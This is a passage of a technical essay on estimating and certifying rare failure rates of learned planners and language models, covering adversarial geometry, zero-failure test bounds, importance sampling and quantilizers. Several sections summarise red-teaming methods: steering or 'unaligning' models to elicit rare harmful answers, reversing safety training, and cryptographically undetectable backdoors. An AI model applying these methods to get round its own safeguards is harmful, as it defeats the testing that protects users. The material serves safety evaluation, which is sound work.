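In a space with many dimensions, failures can be rare and still lie close to typical inputs. Suppose that an input has $n$ coordinates, each drawn independently from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. Nearly all inputs then lie about $\sqrt n$ from the centre. A colour image 224 pixels wide and high has about 150,000 values, so a typical point is about 390 from the centre.

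Let one input in a million be a failure, and place the failures as far from the other inputs as possible. A classical theorem, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, establishes that the best arrangement is a half-space, meaning everything beyond a flat boundary. Only the coordinate perpendicular to the boundary then matters. A bell curve exceeds 4.75 standard deviations about once in a million draws, so the boundary has to sit 4.75 from the centre. Half of all inputs are on the boundary's side of the centre and therefore lie within 4.75 of a failure. Any other arrangement with the same probability brings failures at least as close to half of the inputs. For failures of probability $\mu$ below one half and a standard deviation of $\sigma$,

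$$\text{median distance to a failure} \;\le\; -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ is the value below which a standard bell curve falls with probability $\mu$.

In the image example, a change of 4.75, about 1.2% of the inputs' typical distance from the centre, is enough to turn half of all inputs into failures. A change of 7.1 is enough for 99% of them. Making failures rarer hardly helps, because even at a rate of one in a billion, the upper limit on the median change needed rises only to 6.

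The dimension does not appear in the inequality and matters only because 4.75 is small next to 390. A plan of 25 moves on a flat floor has 50 coordinates, so a typical plan lies about 7 from the centre, and 4.75 is no longer small by comparison. CEM draws its first candidates from a Gaussian, so the theorem applies to them directly, but for such short plans the theorem allows failures to be both rare and fairly distant.

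Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial problem. Points lie on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and a network has to identify the sphere. One network made no errors on 20 million random points. When they searched along the surface of the inner sphere from random starting points, the nearest errors they found were 0.18 away on average. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. If the error rate is one in ten million, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error can be at most about 0.23. For networks that made enough errors to measure, the average distance was close to the limit for their error rate, whatever their architecture.

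After training on a million points, a simpler network, whose boundary is an ellipsoid, had 325 of its 500 coefficients outside the range that a perfect boundary requires, so it certainly made errors. But its estimated error rate was about $10^{-20}$, far too low for random tests to detect. When the same network trained on a constant supply of new points, it learned a perfect boundary. On this problem, then, even very rare failures are close to ordinary points, and only eliminating them removes the danger.

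Real images do not lie on spheres. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) avoids this difficulty by adding Gaussian noise to a real image, so that the theorem applies exactly to the noisy copies. For a small photograph with 3,072 values and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, a typical noisy copy is 5.54 from the original. If 1% of the copies are errors and the boundary is flat, the nearest error is only 0.23 from the original. For most test images in two standard photograph collections, Ford and colleagues found that the distance to the nearest error was close to what a flat boundary predicts. One exception was a network trained to resist attacks on handwritten digits, which had become more robust to small changes but no more accurate in noise.

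*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) proves a related result that doesn't require the classifier to make errors on ordinary inputs. Suppose the images of a class are spread evenly over the space of all possible images, with pixel values from 0 to 1, and the classifier gives that class's label to at most half of the space. Then over 99% of the class's images are either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of an input that gets another label. Opposite corners of the space are about 390 apart. The versions by Gilmer and Ford are more relevant to flawed plans, because in this result the other label may be correct.

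### Whether real data behave this way

The theorems assume inputs that vary about equally in very many directions, but handwritten digits vary a lot in a few directions and hardly at all in most others. Gilmer and colleagues constructed two hypothetical sets of failures for a standard collection of digits. The first contained 1% of the digits and was on average 6.5 away from a digit, while the second contained 0.01% and was on average 0.084 away. The second set was a hundred times smaller but almost eighty times closer, because its boundary cut across a direction in which digits barely vary.

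*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) extends the isoperimetric inequality to Gaussians whose spread differs by direction. For Euclidean distance, $\sigma$ becomes the standard deviation in the direction of greatest variation. A large spread in a single direction can therefore allow failures to be far away.

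They also searched for a set containing about 5% of the images in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, that would grow as little as possible when they added every image within the standard attack budget of 8/255 per colour value. The best set grew only to 6.3%, whereas an earlier search method, introduced in *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), had found nothing better than 18.1%. So a classifier could in principle be wrong on 5% of these photographs while only about another 1% lay within the attack budget of an error. Trained classifiers do much worse. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) cites the gap in the earlier measurements as evidence that this kind of geometry explains only a small part of their vulnerability, and adds that the limits also depend on how the labels are arranged.

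This is the main objection to the geometric argument, and it seems right for these images. But it does not show that real failures are distant, because the set Prescott and colleagues found is hypothetical, and they note that a classifier with those errors may not be learnable.

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, showed what the data must be like for a robust classifier to exist. If some classifier is right on nearly all inputs even after perturbations of size $\varepsilon$, then at least one class must have nearly all its probability in a volume that shrinks like $e^{-n\varepsilon}$ as the dimension $n$ grows. If every class occupies such a small region and the regions are far enough apart, a robust classifier exists, though the proof does not give a way to train one.

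The most recent test, *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, June 2026), examines both sides of the argument. It estimated the volume of image classes by fitting a box around each. The volumes were about $e^{-\lambda n}$, with $\lambda$ between roughly 0.7 and 3 and increasing with resolution. The theorem of Shafahi and colleagues is informative only if $\pi$ times the mean squared change per colour value is at least about $\lambda$. Attacks typically need a mean squared change of 0.0001 or less, so the theorem gives no information about these images.

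Even so, errors became easier to reach at higher resolution. The researchers trained 192 networks on three collections and compared the most robust network at each resolution. From images 64 pixels wide to images 400 pixels wide, the mean squared change that an attack needed fell by a factor of about 6 on one collection and over 20 on another. The factor would have been 1 if resolution had made no difference. It would have been 39, the ratio of the pixel counts, if the total distance to an error had stayed constant, as the Gaussian argument suggests. Shafahi and colleagues proved that enlarging an image by repeating its pixels leaves the fundamental limit on mean squared change unchanged. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the measured effect, which falls between the two cases, comes from the data or from the design of the networks.

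*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) offers a different explanation. Real data occupy a thin sheet within a much larger space. A network can learn to classify points on the sheet correctly and still misclassify points just off it, and many directions lead off the sheet. Something similar may happen to planners, because recorded action sequences are a small part of all possible sequences, and the search can consider sequences unlike the recorded ones. This can't be the whole explanation, since Gilmer and colleagues found errors on the sphere itself, and the flawed plans on the Cube task mostly used actions within the recorded range.

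*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) calls the geometric result a warning, not a proof that robustness on real images is impossible. For certification, the warning means that a low failure rate is no evidence that failures are far away. An engineer who needs them to be far away has to establish that separately.

Distance also protects less against a planner's search than against an attacker with a small budget. CEM can shift its whole sampling distribution a little each round, so it can move far if the ratings keep improving. A plan with an excellent rating is therefore more dangerous to a planner than one with a mediocre rating, even if it is further away.

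### Evidence that failures cluster

The best recent evidence on clustering comes from language models. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (May 2026), Kim, Gu and colleagues generated about 100,000 versions of each of nine school arithmetic problems by changing the names and numbers. They gave these to three small models and recorded which values appeared in the versions each model got wrong. In the leading case for each model, a single value accounted for most of the failures. The last column gives the share that value would have if failures were spread evenly, calculated from the number of possible values.

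| Model | Value that accounts for most failures | Share of failures | Share if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | One part water in a recipe | 86% | 7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | A fraction of 2/7 | 82% | 3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | A field of 35 units | 81% | 11% |

The errors had recognisable causes. Qwen tended to convert one cup of water into 16 teaspoons, although the problem didn't call for a conversion, and gpt-oss repeatedly got 2/7 of 84 wrong.

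Clustering makes a failure rate very sensitive to the reference distribution. In the gpt-oss example, versions with the fraction 2/7 fail about 25 times as often as the average version, so a user who needs that fraction every day can't rely on the average rate. Kim and colleagues use clustering to reduce the number of tests by sampling more heavily where failures are common.

Majority voting makes the pattern clearer by removing occasional errors and leaving systematic ones. Kim and colleagues sampled several answers to each version and counted a failure only if the most common answer was wrong or tied. If a model gets a version wrong in 20% of its answers, that version fails less than 1% of the time with 16 votes. If the model gives the same wrong answer 80% of the time, the version almost always fails.

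To measure the effect, they calculated the total variation distance between the observed failures and an even spread, separately for each quantity that varied in a problem. A distance of 0 means the failures are evenly spread, and a distance near 1 means almost all of them share a few values of that quantity. For Qwen on a problem about fog covering a city, the largest of these distances rose from 0.63 with 4 votes to 0.91 with 16.

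Some of that rise may be an artefact, because voting reduces the number of failures and the measure increases when there are fewer of them. For example, if 20 failures fall at random on a quantity with 70 possible values, at least 50 values have none, so the distance is at least 0.71 without any real clustering. The shares of 81% to 86% are much too large to explain in this way.

Not every problem showed the pattern. On a multi-step problem about popcorn, Gemini failed on 2.6% of versions, and the distance stayed near 0.2 regardless of the number of votes. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on clustering and may do little better than uniform sampling when errors are diffuse, for example when a model is weak at a task.

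The evidence for clustering is also limited to combinations of model and problem that failed at rates of about 0.02% or more. The other nine of the 27 combinations produced no failures in about 100,000 versions, so the analysis leaves them out. These are the most reliable combinations, and the closest to what a strict certificate would require. Kim and colleagues expect that more testing might reveal patterns there too, but they have no data on it.

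None of these models is a planner, and comparable counts for planners are scarce. In the Wall results, one labelling error caused most of the failures, which suggests that they form a cluster. Attacks on the Go program KataGo have also repeatedly exploited variants of one weakness. But both cases were discovered because someone was investigating a conspicuous failure, so they can't show how often failures cluster in planners generally.

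### Reach depends on the search

Whether failures are hard to reach depends on the search as much as on the failures. On Wall, CEM's success rate halved between round 11 and round 60, although the model and its set of flawed plans stayed the same. A claim that a planner rarely reaches its failures therefore has to specify the search method, the number of candidates and the number of rounds.

Random testing is a weak way to search for errors. In the experiment with the spheres, 20 million random draws produced no errors, while a search that used the network's gradients found them from ordinary starting points within 1,000 steps. A planner's search has a similar advantage because it uses the model's ratings to decide where to look next. So finding no flawed plans in random tests is only weak evidence that CEM won't select one.

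At the extreme, *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) proves that, under cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a model can plant failures close to every input, and no efficient test can find those failures without a secret key.

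## How many tests does it take to bound a failure rate?

Random testing is a slow way to find rare failures, but a long run of tests without a failure still supports a bound. The bound holds whether the failures are clustered or scattered, near or far. Let $p$ be the failure rate and $n$ the number of independent tests, all of them successful. The probability of such a clean run is $(1-p)^n$, which is small when $p$ is large. An engineer who wants 95% confidence rules out every $p$ that would make a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest rate left satisfies

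$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A bound of one in 100,000 therefore requires about 300,000 tests without a failure. The CEM planner on the Wall task rates 9,000 action sequences in every search, so testing it would require 2.7 billion ratings as well as 300,000 executions. A small test set gives a weak bound even when the planner passes every test. The planner that solved all 50 of its PointMaze problems could still fail on up to 5.8% of such problems.

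Good planners can also fail this test. A planner with a failure rate of exactly 1 in 100,000 has only a 5% chance of getting through 300,000 tests without a failure, and one with a rate of 1 in a million has a 74% chance. The data are still useful after a single failure, but the bound rises from $3/n$ to about $4.7/n$. An engineer who allows for one failure in advance therefore needs about 474,000 tests to support the same claim.

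Measuring a rate takes even more tests than bounding it. Kim and colleagues calculate that measuring a rate of one in 100,000 with a standard error of a tenth of that rate takes about ten million tests. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) stress in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* that a count of zero doesn't measure the rate. They cite an evaluation that recorded no instances of the target misbehaviour in 2,800 runs, even though the true rate could have been about 0.1%.

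### What counts as a test

Tests are independent if, for a fixed failure rate, the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. If an engineer picks 3,000 starting positions and runs 100 nearly identical variations of each, the 300,000 results may amount to only 3,000 independent ones, in which case the bound is one in 1,000. Successive steps of one episode are not independent tests either. If the engineer fixes a fault in the planner, the earlier results are for a different planner, so the count has to start again.

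In their arithmetic study, Kim and colleagues give an upper limit of 0.00053% on the failure rate, at 99% confidence, for model and problem pairs with no failures in a million draws. To save computation, they drew the votes from a stored pool of 16 to 40 answers for each of about 100,000 versions of a problem. Strictly, the limit therefore applies to votes over the stored answers, not fresh ones.

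The tests must also come from the distribution that the planner will face in deployment, and each test must execute the plan that the search selects, not a random candidate.

For language models, the way the model picks its words is part of the distribution being tested. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests. With greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Users usually get sampled answers, so a test with one greedy answer per request is weak evidence about what they will see.

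The bound also depends on the check that labels the results. If the check misses half of all failures at random, the true bound is twice as high as the calculated one. If it can't detect a certain kind of failure, no number of tests can bound how often that kind occurs.

### Sampling where failures are likely

Importance sampling reduces the number of tests by drawing more of them from places where failures are likely, then correcting for the excess. Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $Q$ the *proposal*, the distribution that the tester actually samples. With $f(z)=1$ if the test on situation $z$ fails and 0 otherwise, the estimate from $n$ situations $z_1, \dots, z_n$ drawn from $Q$ is

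$$\hat p = \frac{w_1 f(z_1) + \dots + w_n f(z_n)}{n}, \qquad \text{with weights } w_i = P(z_i)/Q(z_i)$$

If the proposal distribution draws a situation 100 times as often as it occurs in service, a failure there counts as one hundredth of a failure. The estimate is correct on average for any proposal distribution that gives some probability to every situation in which the planner can fail.

The proposal determines how much the estimate varies. The ideal one is $Q^*(z) = f(z)P(z)/p$, which draws only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in service. Every weight then equals $p$, so a single test gives $p$ exactly. Nobody can build this proposal without already knowing $p$ and the location of every failure, but it shows what a learned proposal should approximate.

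Kim and colleagues learned theirs with the cross-entropy method, the same procedure that a CEM planner uses to find plans with a low predicted cost. Here it looks for failures:

1. Start with a proposal that gives every name and number in the arithmetic problem an equal chance.
2. Draw a batch of versions, run the model on them and keep the ones it gets wrong.
3. Weight each of these by $P/Q$, so that the new proposal follows the true distribution of failures and not just the failures the current proposal favours.
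4. Move the proposal a tenth of the way towards the weighted failures, and repeat for ten rounds.

A batch without failures leaves the proposal unchanged. With a failure rate of one in 100,000 and batches of 1,000, about 90% of the time all ten rounds would produce no failures and the proposal would never change.

The last step is to mix the original distribution back in, a precaution known as defensive sampling:

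$$\tilde Q = (1-\lambda)\,Q + \lambda P$$

No weight $P/\tilde Q$ can then exceed $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, a tenth of the tests are ordinary random tests and the largest possible weight is 10.

In the best case, Kim and colleagues reached a given precision with 156 times fewer model runs than uniform sampling. That case was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, with 16 votes per answer, on the problem where a field of 35 units caused most of the failures. With 4 votes on the same problem, the reduction was a factor of 1.06. Across the 17 model-problem pairs, with the most votes tried for each model and $\lambda = 0.1$, the median reduction was a factor of 4.6. There was no reduction on the popcorn problem, where Gemini's errors were spread out.

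Even these figures are somewhat favourable, because Kim and colleagues counted only settings in which the 99% intervals contained the true rate in about 99 of 100 repetitions. They could check this against exhaustive results, which an engineer testing a new system would not have.

### When the proposal misses a region

A planner might have two separate failure regions, A and B, each with a probability of 0.00005, for a true failure rate of 0.0001. The learned proposal covers A but not B. The tester draws 10,000 samples from a mixture with $\lambda = 0.1$.

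About 9,000 of the samples land in A, each with a tiny weight, and together they give an accurate estimate of A's probability. Only the ordinary part of the mixture can reach B. The chance that a given sample lands there is $0.1 \times 0.00005$, so the probability that all 10,000 miss is

$$(1-0.000005)^{10{,}000} \approx 95\%$$

The estimate is then 0.00005, half the true value. Its 95% interval, calculated from the observed weights, runs from about 0.0000497 to 0.0000503. In most of the remaining 5% of cases, one sample hits B with a weight of 10 and adds 0.001, making the estimate about ten times the true value. The average over many repetitions is correct, but hardly any single estimate is close.

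Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, give a formula that explains why the interval is so misleading. Let $r$ be the share of the proposal's samples that fail. Let $D$ measure how unevenly the proposal magnifies different failures (it is the chi-square divergence between the true distribution of failures and the proposal's). Then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{p^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{D}{r}\right]$$

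In the example, $r$ is 0.9, which looks excellent, but $D$ is about 45,000 because the proposal makes A more likely and B less likely. The true standard error is more than a thousand times the one the tester calculates. Nearly all of $D$ comes from failures in B, which the tester has not seen. This is why Yang and colleagues warn that the observed weights cannot be used to certify that a proposal covers every kind of failure.

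The ordinary samples in the mixture bound the rate of failures the proposal has missed. There are about $\lambda n = 1{,}000$ of them, and if none fails outside A, the remaining failure rate is at most $3/1{,}000$. This is sixty times B's actual rate of 0.00005, and a weaker bound than the tester would have got if all 10,000 tests had used ordinary samples. Importance sampling makes the estimate for known failure regions more precise, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to rule out other regions unless the tester can assume there are none.

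Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive a bound that remains valid when the proposal has missed something. A viable initial set is a set of starting states from which a controlled system meets its specification. With $\hat V$ for the variance of the weighted results and $\beta$ for the accepted probability of error, the failure rate is at most

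$$\hat p + \sqrt{\frac{2\hat V\ln(2/\beta)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\beta)}{3(n-1)}\cdot\frac{1}{\lambda}$$

The last term grows with the largest possible weight, even if that weight never occurred. In the example with regions A and B, the bound is about 0.0087 at 95% confidence, which is valid but 87 times the true rate.

The formula is more useful when failures are less rare and the sample is large. Dietrich and colleagues tested a simulated quadrotor that had to climb above a certain height within a second and then stay between two limits. A million samples, 85% of them from the ordinary distribution, gave a bound of 0.0138, compared with 0.0143 from a million ordinary tests and a true rate of about 0.0137. The bound held even though the learned failure region left out some failures. In a braking task, where the failures lay in a thin strip along the edge of the set, the gap between the bound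 and the true rate shrank roughly in proportion to $1/n$, instead of the usual $1/\sqrt n$.

### From a simulated humanoid to a commercial truck

Researchers have applied these ideas to learned agents since at least 2018, when Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested a simulated driver and a simulated humanoid that had to stay standing (*Rigorous Agent Evaluation*). The median humanoid agent fell in about one of every 110,000 randomly started episodes. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall, a tester would need about 330,000 episodes, more than the 300,000 the agent was trained on.

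So few failures provide little data for learning a proposal. Uesato and colleagues therefore used earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often, to train a network that predicts failure from the starting position and the stage of training. To find failures in the finished agent, they drew a batch of starting positions, ran the agent only from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until it failed. This reduced the median number of runs needed to find a failure from 110,000 to 33 for the humanoid and from 1,000 to 5 for the driver.

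The same network can serve as a proposal for estimating the failure rate. It has to rank the starting positions sensibly, but its predicted probabilities don't have to be right, since predictions that are ten times too high everywhere give the same proposal. The ranking can be sensible only if the finished agent fails in ways related to its predecessors' failures, so a new kind of failure that appears late in training would be a missed region.

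*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies two newer search methods to the driving software of a commercial truck. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple planner from the research literature crashed in 40.1% of random simulations. The commercial planner had no collisions in 2,000 such simulations, which bounds its collision rate at about 0.15% for this scenario and noise model.

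The first method, adaptive stress testing, uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses the noise. The agent is rewarded for causing collisions and for choosing noise that is likely to occur. After 1,000 training episodes, it caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 further episodes. The second method, diffusion-based failure sampling, trains a generative model on the noise sequences that bring the vehicles closest together, then samples new sequences from it and retrains. This method caused collisions in about 3% of 300 episodes. Warner and colleagues judged that four of these nine collisions were physically unavoidable by the time the danger was apparent, and that the other five were due to planner errors.

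These percentages are attackers' success rates. Warner and colleagues did not reweight them into a failure rate for ordinary service, and the method with the higher percentage is not clearly the better one for estimating that rate. Its collisions followed very similar patterns and needed noise that was much less probable. The diffusion model found failures that were about as probable as ordinary noise and more varied, and a proposal for importance sampling needs that variety. The noise comes from a specification of the worst sensor allowed, so a reweighted rate would apply to that specification and not to any particular truck.

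In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on ground with bumps and hollows. At each step, a learned network scored the risk of 10,000 possible terrain shapes, and the test sampled risky shapes more often. After reweighting the results of 119,990 runs to correct for this, they estimated that the original controller failed at a rate of 0.000358, or about one run in 2,800. The same number of ordinary runs would have contained about 43 failures. The risk-weighted runs contained at least 681, because the original controller failed in 681 runs where an improved one succeeded. The improved system's estimated failure rate was 0.000147.

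The weight of a run is the product of the weights of its steps. Mixing in 1% of the ordinary distribution caps the weight of one step at 100, but the product over 40 steps could still be enormous, so He and colleagues also monitor the cumulative weight. A single risk network selects the training data, determines when the improved controller takes over, and selects the test terrain, so training, control and testing could all miss a danger that the network does not detect.

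A small weighted sample can establish little about a failure rate. In a physical experiment, He and colleagues ran 50 weighted trials in which a robot arm had to put a banana on a plate. The weights were so uneven that the effective sample size, $(\sum W_i)^2/\sum W_i^2$, was only 12.4. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7%, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%.

### Rare answers from language models

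For a language model, the tester can construct the proposal by altering the model. Both versions assign a probability to every possible answer, so the importance weights are easy to calculate. The main design question is how to alter a model that rarely fails so that it fails more often but in the same ways.

Angell and colleagues use activation steering to build the proposal, the model they sample from. They average the original model's internal activations over harmful examples and over harmless ones, then add the difference to the activations while the model writes. To keep the proposal close to the original, they mix the word probabilities of the steered and original models or switch back to the original after a number of words. They choose these settings by a cross-entropy criterion. The estimates matched those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were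 enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. Each estimate applies to one exact wording of a request, and harmless rewording could change the probability by several orders of magnitude.

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, alters the model's weights and reaches much rarer events. It trains the proposal to increase a smooth approximation of the event, with a penalty for departing from the original model. They tested it on 319 events, most of which were the appearance of a particular token in a short text by GPT-2 Small or Gemma-2. They chose these events because the true probability can be calculated from the model's next-token probabilities, even when it is one in a billion.

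For texts of 50 tokens and events with probabilities between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$, the method needed about 1,100 samples to bring 95% of estimates within a factor of ten of the truth, while direct sampling needed 92 million. The method reduced computation by a factor of more than 800, even counting the computation used to train the proposal. The gains were much smaller, at most a factor of 11, for events that required three tokens in any order. For the most common of these events, the method used over 100 times as much computation as direct sampling.

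The stand-in has to be high wherever the event can occur. Suppose the event is that an agent deletes important data. A stand-in that covers every kind of delete command wastes some samples on harmless deletions, but that is a minor problem. If the stand-in covers only one command, it shifts the proposal away from the others, and the penalty for departing from the original model can't correct this.

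Reichherzer and colleagues provide a real case of missed regions, along with a partial remedy. Their method, Amplify, Locate, Estimate, requires two versions of a model, $M$ before safety training and $N$ after it, and runs the effect of the training in reverse. For each next token $u$ after the text $h$, the amplified model has

$$\log p_\alpha(u\mid h) = \log p_M(u\mid h) + \alpha\,[\log p_M(u\mid h) - \log p_N(u\mid h)] - \log Z_\alpha(h)$$

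where $Z_\alpha$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Setting $\alpha=-1$ gives the safer model, $\alpha=0$ the original, and positive values give models that are less safe than either.

In the main example, a model has to write a comparison of two secret codes whose running time reveals nothing about them, and it fails if it writes an ordinary equality test. Two thousand samples from the safer model typically contain no failures. At $\alpha = 4.5$, 124 of 1,024 samples were failures. The method sets $\alpha$ using a preliminary scan of samples that don't need labels.

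It then makes two estimates from the same batch, one by importance sampling and the other by extrapolation. The second method assumes that the logarithm of the failure rate is linear in $\alpha$, calculates the slope from the token probabilities of the failures, and extrapolates back to the safer model. Of 41 estimates made by extrapolation, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, for failure rates as low as a few in 100,000.

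The two estimates differ most on longer programs, which can fail in several ways. The selection below shows each estimate divided by the directly counted rate, so 1 is perfect. Coverage is the share of directly observed failures whose program also appears among the amplified failures.

| Directly counted rate | Coverage | Straight-line estimate | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00012 | 0% | 1.31 | 0.013 |
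| 0.00010 | 0% | 0.86 | 11 |
| 0.00008 | 12% | 0.12 | 0.041 |
| 0.0039 | 90% | 5.03 | 1.32 |
| 0.00009 | 94% | 1.86 | 0.80 |
| 0.00019 | 97% | 1.88 | 1.08 |

In the first row, importance sampling gives about 0.013 times the true rate, with a 95% interval from 0.008 to 0.02 times. In the second row, its estimate is too high because the sample happened to include a rare failure with a huge weight. When coverage is high, importance sampling is more accurate than the straight-line estimate, but an auditor can't calculate the coverage without the lengthy direct count that importance sampling is meant to replace. The straight-line estimate is less sensitive to missing failures, but it depends on the line staying straight where the auditor has no measurements. A large gap between the two estimates is a useful warning, though agreement doesn't prove that either is right.

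### Extrapolating to inputs nobody has tested

A developer who has tested only a few thousand requests may also need to know how bad the worst of a billion future requests will be. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability that the model misbehaves on each test request, and studies how the highest of these probabilities are distributed. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, implies that such tails often form a straight line on suitable logarithmic scales.

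Suppose one request in ten has a probability above $10^{-6}$ of causing misbehaviour, one in a hundred has a probability above $10^{-5}$, and one in a thousand has a probability above $10^{-4}$. If the pattern continues, one request in a million has a probability above 10%, and a service that answers a billion requests a day receives a thousand such requests daily.

The forecast works only if the test requests represent future ones and the test reaches far enough into the tail for the simple shape to have set in. Jones and colleagues hope to meet the first condition with records of past use or small trial releases. A trigger that occurs in one request in a million and always causes misbehaviour would leave no trace in a test of a few thousand requests, so the forecast would miss it. The approach therefore suits failures that are extreme versions of something already visible in the test, and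 is of little use for failures with a separate cause. Jones and colleagues suggest updating forecasts during deployment, when new requests can show whether the pattern still holds.

### Estimates from inside the network

Another approach tries to calculate the probability of a rare output without producing it. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how often a given token is a small model's most probable next token on random inputs. Besides two kinds of importance sampling, they tried methods that record the network's internal activations on ordinary inputs and fit a distribution to them. The best of these splits each activation into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines parts from different inputs. A thousand inputs provide a million combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if none of the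 thousand inputs did.

In two sets of results, each averaged over eight kinds of input, this method had error scores of 3.8 and 4.9, where lower is better. The best importance sampling method scored 2.2 and 3.2, and always guessing the same probability scored 6.5 and 6.9. So the activations contain information about outputs nobody has observed, but searching for inputs, as importance sampling does, worked better on these small models.

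A successor, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), replaces the assumption of independent parts with a technique called multilevel splitting. The technique samples a population of activations from a fitted distribution, keeps those closest to producing the rare output, and makes varied copies of them to restore the population. If each round keeps half, 20 rounds reach an event with a probability of about one in a million. In its ideal form, the technique gives the right probability on average, but only for the fitted distribution. Any mismatch between that distribution and the real one carries over into the estimate, and the mismatch is hardest to detect in the tail, where there are the fewest data.

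These internal methods also have a limitation specific to learned planners, because they estimate how often a network produces a certain output and so can count only failures that are recognisable from the output alone. Flawed plans usually can't be recognised that way, as the Wall results showed. Internal estimates could measure how often a planner proposes an action that is always forbidden, but to learn how often its plans fail, someone still has to execute them in the world or in a simulator more accurate than the planner's own model.

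## Does a bound measured on ordinary actions survive the planner's choice?

A failure rate measured on reference plans carries over to the planner's choices only if something limits how strongly the search favours some plans over others. Let $P$ be the reference distribution and $\pi$ the distribution of the plans the planner selects. Suppose that, in every situation, the planner never makes a plan more than $r$ times as likely as $P$ does. Then for any set $F$ of failing plans,

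$$\pi(F)=\sum_{a\in F}\pi(a)\;\le\; r\sum_{a\in F}P(a)=r\,P(F)$$

If one reference plan in 10,000 fails and $r = 100$, at most 1% of the selected plans fail. The argument assumes nothing about the model, its ratings or how the failures are arranged. It requires only that failures be rare under $P$, in the same mix of situations that the planner will meet. Improving the bound requires knowing more about the failures, because they may all be among the plans the planner most prefers.

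Best-of-$N$ selection satisfies the condition with $r = N$, because a plan can be chosen only if it is among the $N$ candidates drawn, which happens with probability at most $N P(a)$. With 100 candidates, the bound is the same 1%. With 9,000, it is 90%, while the exact best-of-$N$ calculation gives 59% in the worst case.

There is no useful $r$ for CEM. A plan of 25 moves on a flat floor has 50 coordinates. If the search only halves the spread of each one, the plan at the centre of the narrowed distribution becomes at least $2^{50}$ (about $10^{15}$) times as likely as before. If a planner always returns the same plan in a given situation, no finite $r$ exists in a continuous space, because any single plan has probability zero under $P$.

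Carrying a bound over in this way takes many more tests than testing the planner directly. By the zero-failure bound, showing that the reference rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean tests, whereas 300 clean tests of the planner's own choices would support the same 1% bound. But the carried-over bound covers every planner within the limit, including those not yet built, and the engineer doesn't have to execute an untested planner's choices to establish it.

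The inequality holds for successes too. If one reference plan in 10,000 reaches the goal, a planner with $r = 100$ reaches it at most 1% of the time. Random movements are therefore a poor reference for a hard task, and most proposals instead use human demonstrations or an earlier, trusted system.

### Limits on the average departure

Many training methods limit how far a policy departs from a reference on average. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio $\pi(a)/P(a)$ over the policy's own choices. Another is the chi-squared divergence, which is the average squared ratio over the reference distribution, minus one. A policy whose ratio never exceeds 100 has an average squared ratio of at most 100 and a KL divergence of at most $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$. The converse is false, and the difference is large for rare failures:

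| Limit on the planner | Highest failure rate if 1 in 10,000 reference plans fails | Highest failure rate if 1 in 1,000,000 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Ratio at most 100 for every plan | 1% | 0.01% |
| Average squared ratio at most 100 | 10% | 1% |
| KL divergence at most 4.6 | 57% | 38% |

With a KL limit, making failures a hundred times rarer among ordinary actions barely lowers the bound on the planner's failure rate, because the planner can stay within the limit while making a few very improbable plans much more likely. A certificate for rare failures therefore needs a limit on the ratio of each plan's probability under the planner to its probability under ordinary behavior.

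### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) builds this limit into the choice itself. Instead of the best-rated action, it picks one at random from the top fraction $q$ of the reference distribution, ranked by rating. The proof of its guarantee takes two lines. For any cost $c$ that is never negative,

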